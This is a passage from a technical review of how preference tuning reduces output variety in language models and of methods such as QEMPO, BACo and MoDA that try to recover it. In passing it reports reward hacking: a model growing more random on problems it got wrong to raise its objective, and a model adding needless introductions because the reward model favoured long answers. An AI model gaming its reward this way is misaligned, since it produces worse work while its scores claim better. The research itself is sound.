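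Jain and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between quality and diversity may come from measuring both badly. When they sampled GPT-4o in various ways, vocabulary diversity rose as reward-model scores fell. The trade-off almost disappeared when they counted meaningfully different responses and rated quality with a checklist written for each prompt. However, the checklist scores run only from 1 to 5, so they could miss small losses of quality. The experiment also compared ways of sampling from one finished model, so it doesn't show what tuning had already removed.

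Their categories do help reconcile the conflicting evidence on open-ended requests. Lake and colleagues asked mainly for information, opinions and advice. For these requests, the useful variety is in the viewpoints, and one long answer can present several. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 58% of the collected requests were for creative content. A story has one plot, so a reader who wants a different one needs the next sample to be different.

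## Can quality rise without variety falling?

If two methods improve the same model to the same quality but one leaves its outputs more varied, the other lost more variety than the improvement required. Even if every known method loses variety, this comparison can't show that the loss is necessary, because a better method may exist.

In the four-output model from the second section, A and C have a reward of 1.0, B has 0.8 and D has 0. With a penalty strength of b = 0.1, preference tuning reaches an average reward of 0.98 and an effective number of 2.3. The most varied distribution with the same average reward produces A and C 45% of the time each and B 9% of the time, with an effective number of 2.6. Preference tuning gives less variety only because it keeps A three times as common as C, which does not improve quality.

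B, however, falls to 9% in both distributions, and no distribution with that average reward can produce it noticeably more often. If quality means a high average reward, achieving it requires losing most of B, but if quality only means avoiding D, a developer can remove D and keep B at 43%.

The loss of variety also depends on how much the developer trusts the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that variety is the rational response when the reward is uncertain, and proposes training on a range of possible reward functions and scoring answers as a set. For example, if 60% of readers like only river metaphors and 40% like only glacier metaphors, two river metaphors please 60% of readers, while one of each gives every reader something they like.

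### Comparing curves instead of points

A quality-diversity frontier is the set of combinations of quality and diversity where no available method or setting offers more of one without less of the other. To draw a curve for one method, a researcher varies a setting such as sampling temperature, penalty strength or training length, and measures quality and diversity at each value. The researcher can then compare the diversity of two methods at the same quality.

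Comparing models only at their default settings can be misleading. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) re-examined claims that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models. One common test used text from an artificial source with known probabilities and scored samples by how improbable they were under that source, so lower scores were better. The best published GAN scored 6.91 and an ordinary model scored 9.40. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the ordinary model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.4, its score fell to 5.50. At a temperature near zero, where a model produces almost the same sentence every time, it scored 4.58.

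The GANs' apparent gain in quality could therefore have come from less varied text. When the researchers compared whole temperature curves, the ordinary models matched the best GAN-like alternative on artificial data and beat all of them on real text. Researchers still need this precaution because a standard quality score can look good merely because a model's output has become less random. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) uses temperature sweeps for this reason.

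The sampling rule can also affect quality at a given level of diversity. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* compared 20 sampling configurations at equal levels of diversity, using over 38,000 human ratings. All the rules gave similar quality at high diversity, but nucleus sampling gave the best quality at lower diversity. Nucleus sampling picks each word from the smallest group of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a fixed threshold.

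Matching average quality is still not enough to show that the extra variety is good. In the four-output model, removing D gives an average reward of 0.91 and an effective number of 2.7. Another distribution has the same average reward and an effective number of 3.3, but 4% of its outputs are D. The most convincing comparisons therefore match average quality and measure variety only among good outputs.

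### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a tuned model's output more varied. At temperature t, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one word is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 10 times as likely at temperature 2. The change makes improbable words more likely, whether they begin a fresh idea or a mistake.

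Verine and colleagues explain why raising the temperature produces so many mistakes. At most points in a text, only a small part of the vocabulary makes sense. They estimate that in programming problems, 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the probability of the next word. A higher temperature shifts probability to the remaining words, and the model has many chances to pick one in a long text. If the chance of an unacceptable word rises from 0.1% to 1% per word, the share of 200-word stories without one falls from 82% to 13%.

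Raising the temperature may not make a text's content more varied, even when the text stays readable. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that higher temperatures made the vocabulary of stories more varied but had no consistent effect on variety in meaning.

Verine and colleagues propose training models for coverage first, then lowering the temperature if quality is too low. Their method, TruncR, reverses an existing one, Trunc, which skips the training texts to which the model assigns the lowest probability. TruncR trains only on texts below a probability threshold, so training focuses on what the model covers worst. On stories written by a 1-billion-parameter model, both methods had a precision of 85.5%, and TruncR's recall was barely higher, at 9.3% against 8.9% for Trunc.

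Another of their training losses, λ-PR, had a recall of 12.6%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training, and almost the same precision (81.3% against 81.4%). The comparison is therefore at equal quality, but the researchers designed the loss to improve the same kind of precision and recall they used to score it. On MAUVE, a separate score for how closely generated text matches human text, λ-PR did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 0.096 against 0.104.

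On programming problems, recall is measured as pass@100 minus pass@1. TruncR raised the same small model's recall from 36.6 to 43.3 points, but pass@1 fell from 42.0% to 29.8%. Adding recall to pass@1 shows that pass@100 also fell, from 78.6% to 73.1%. The model therefore solved fewer problems even with 100 attempts, and recall rose only because pass@1 fell further than pass@100.

A larger model gained some real variety from c-Div, a loss that gives more weight to words to which the model assigns low probability. Its pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6%, while its pass@1 fell only from 8.8% to 8.2%.

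### Bringing back parts of the base model

The base model may still produce the good answers that tuning made rare, so several methods combine it with its tuned version. These methods need no further training, so they cannot have been trained to raise a diversity score without adding real variety.

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs*, build a network by taking the layers nearest the input from the tuned model and the rest from the base model. They change the point where the layers switch to trade quality against variety. They compared this with changing the temperature of either model, using 500 inputs per task and ten outputs per input.

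Each curve's score is the area of quality-diversity combinations that its points match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. For translations by LLaMA 2, using embedding distance as diversity, the area was 17.6 for the merged models and at most 7.7 for temperature sampling. For summaries, it was 10.3 against 3.3. With Qwen 2.5, the merged models did no better than changing the base model's temperature.

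The Qwen comparison is hard to interpret because the tuned model did worse than its base model on both translation and summarization. Sumita and colleagues had given the tuned model plain text rather than the conversation format it was trained on. They measured quality only on these two tasks, using automatic scores that compare the output with a reference text. For stories and dialogue, where variety matters more, they measured only diversity. They used one encoder and no human raters.

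*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that switches between the base model and the tuned model while generating text. In the best version, BACo, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. For everything else, the base model chooses the next word when its uncertainty is above a threshold, and the tuned model chooses otherwise. Changing the threshold adjusts the trade-off between quality and diversity.

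BACo starts from two models that differ widely in variety and quality. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B contained 8.1 different meanings on average, with a mean reward of 1.28, while the tuned version's answers contained 2.6, with a mean reward of 7.62. Across 22 pairings of a diversity score with a quality score, BACo's curve covered an average area of 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the best earlier method.

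However, a method can cover a large area and still have poor variety. On one set of prompts, switching between the models at random covered an area of 0.451, nearly as much as the best rule's 0.474. Most of random switching's advantage came from varied wording, and it never gave the best result on one of the main measures of variety in meaning.

Wang and colleagues also asked four expert annotators to compare answers from BACo and the tuned model at almost equal rewards (5.85 and 5.93). On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests, the annotators found BACo's answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the tuned model's.

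This is the best evidence from human raters for any of these methods, but the comparison favors BACo. The tuned model had a mean reward of 7.62 at its default settings in the preliminary test, so the researchers had probably raised its temperature to bring the reward down to 5.93. If so, the ratings show that BACo is a better source of variety than a high temperature, but not that it matches the tuned model's normal quality.

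A more cautious method, from *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), uses the tuned model to discard improbable next words, then averages its predictions with the base model's over the words that remain. For stories, this raised variety, measured by Vendi score, in four of five models, while precision held steady or improved slightly. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, had lost the least variety in tuning. Precision is only a rough check on quality, and the study used no human raters. Averaging before discarding words gave more variety but often produced poor text.

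### Making variety the goal and quality the condition

Preference tuning maximizes reward and penalizes change. In their method, QEMPO, Pan and colleagues instead maximize the entropy of the output distribution, provided that the average reward stays at a set level. The solution is

`p(y) = exp( λ r(y) ) / Z`

where λ is set to reach the required reward. The starting model's probabilities have disappeared from the formula, so equally rewarded outputs become equally likely. This is how the calculation above raised C to 45%.

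A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Its formula takes the ordinary preference-tuning optimum and raises the probability of each whole output to a power below 1, which is equivalent to applying a higher temperature to complete answers rather than single words. With the published settings, that temperature is 1.4. The proof that QEMPO-KL has higher entropy than preference tuning compares the two at the same penalty strength, and in the four-output model the extra entropy lowers the average reward, so the proof does not show that variety can increase without reducing quality.

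Pan and colleagues trained four models on preference data and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They used GPT-4o to rate the quality of the responses.

| Model | Variety in meaning: start, preference tuning, QEMPO | Quality: start, preference tuning, QEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.2, 28.7, 30.2 | 6.00, 6.30, 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.5, 29.1, 30.8 | 5.32, 5.68, 5.82 |
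| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0, 27.4, 28.3 | 7.78, 7.90, 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6, 27.7, 28.7 | 7.67, 7.80, 7.84 |

QEMPO gave more variety than preference tuning on all four models, with quality at least as high. On three of them, it improved both variety and quality over the starting model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it avoided only about half of the loss in variety.

The result is more credible because the models were not trained to maximize the diversity score. But the researchers tested preference tuning at only one penalty strength, and another might have narrowed the gap. They also used no human raters. The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether the diversity lost at that stage was avoidable.

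Their mathematics test gives a more direct answer. QEMPO and preference tuning were about equally accurate on a single attempt (pass@1), but QEMPO solved more problems when allowed many attempts (pass@k), especially on harder tests. Only correct answers count toward pass@k, so more varied errors cannot explain the advantage. Preference tuning therefore made at least some correct solutions rarer than that accuracy required.

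At first, QEMPO let the model improve its training objective by becoming more random on problems it got wrong, and the model's reward fell sharply. The researchers corrected this by counting entropy only when the answers were correct.

### Training a model to disagree with itself

A developer can also reward variety directly. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains one model to play six numbered roles that compete to give different answers. For the prompt "Name a shade of blue", it works as follows.

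1. Before training, the starting model answers the prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. MoDA sets a quality threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5), or 3.5.

2. During training, the model answers six times. Each time, its instructions begin with a different role number, such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so any specialization has to develop in training.

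3. The reward model scores the six answers. Each receives a quality reward that rises with its score but levels off above the threshold.

4. An encoder embeds the answers. Each one above the threshold also earns a diversity reward, equal to half its cosine distance from the most similar of the other five. If two roles answer "navy", neither earns anything for diversity, while "cerulean" does. A paragraph about sourdough is the most unusual answer of all, but it falls below the threshold and earns nothing.

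5. MoDA subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. It then makes answers with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty.

Once the model is trained, users include the role numbers when they want several ideas and leave them out when they want one answer. In 100 answers, the trained model named 40 shades of blue, compared with 18 for the starting model, Qwen3-8B.

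The quality threshold is essential. Rewarding only diversity made the model more varied than the full method did, but its accuracy on standard tests collapsed when it used the roles. Rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, without a threshold, had little effect at a low diversity weight and lowered accuracy at higher weights.

Other methods guard against the same kind of gaming. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, multiplies an image's advantage by its diversity instead of adding a bonus, so a bad image isn't rewarded for being unusual. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (DIVER, 2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. As described earlier, DIVER mostly added variation within the same approach to a problem. Checking correctness prevents rewards for varied errors, but not for superficial differences between correct answers.

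MoDA's main comparison does not match quality properly. It plots the variety of the model's answers to chatbot requests with the roles against its accuracy on standard tests without them. Neither number shows whether the varied answers were good.

NoveltyBench gives a better test because it measures the quality of the open-ended answers. When Qwen3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning first, MoDA raised the mean embedding distance from 0.22 to 0.47 and quality from 4.58 to 5.47. Embedding distance is close to what MoDA rewards in training, but variety also rose when measured by a separate classifier trained to judge whether two answers differ, from 0.49 without MoDA to 0.54 with it.

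With written-out reasoning, the distance rose further, from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On the chatbot requests, the distance reached 0.91, so the average similarity between answers to the same request was 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. They used a different encoder, but a similarity as low as 0.09 suggests that many answers were off topic. The threshold may allow this because it can be well below the starting model's average, as in the example above.

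The reward model can also be gamed. It gave long answers higher scores, and a version of GLM-4-9B trained with MoDA learned to add unnecessary introductions. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the introductions raised the score only to about 3.3.

### Tasks where variety still cost quality

Like autoguidance in image generators, these methods show that common ways of improving quality reduce variety more than necessary. They do not show how much more, because most of the training experiments start with models that earlier tuning had already made less varied. Outside mathematics and programming, the studies also measure the variety of all answers rather than only the good ones.

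On some tasks, every method increased variety but lowered quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with two earlier methods, DivPO and DARLING. DivPO is a form of DPO that trains the model to prefer rare, good answers to common, poor ones. DARLING multiplies a quality reward by a learned diversity reward. In HypoBench, the model proposes a hypothesis that could explain a dataset. In PreScience, it reads a set of earlier papers and writes the title and abstract of a plausible next one. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without written-out reasoning. Each cell gives the mean embedding distance, then the quality score.

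| | NoveltyBench | HypoBench | PreScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.22, 4.58 | 0.14, 4.03 | 0.16, 4.25 |
| DARLING | 0.28, 5.24 | 0.22, 3.44 | 0.54, 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.38, 4.87 | 0.20, 3.89 | 0.23, 3.96 |
| MoDA | 0.47, 5.47 | 0.55, 3.80 | 0.18, 3.96 |

All three methods improved both quality and variety on NoveltyBench, but all three lowered quality on the scientific tasks. On HypoBench, MoDA nearly quadrupled the distance and lost 6% of its quality, while DARLING gained much less variety and lost 15% of its quality. On PreScience, MoDA lost 7% of its quality and gained almost no variety.

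Quality and distance scores sometimes rose together even on scientific tasks, which may leave less room for variety because a hypothesis has to fit the data and a new paper has to follow from earlier work. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, DivPO slightly improved both scores on PreScience, from 0.14 to 0.19 for distance and from 3.79 to 3.87 for quality. MoDA did the same for Llama 3.1 8B on HypoBench, although those hypotheses became less varied according to the separate classifier. Some hypotheses may also score lower on quality merely because they are unusual, in which case part of the measured loss of quality is not real.
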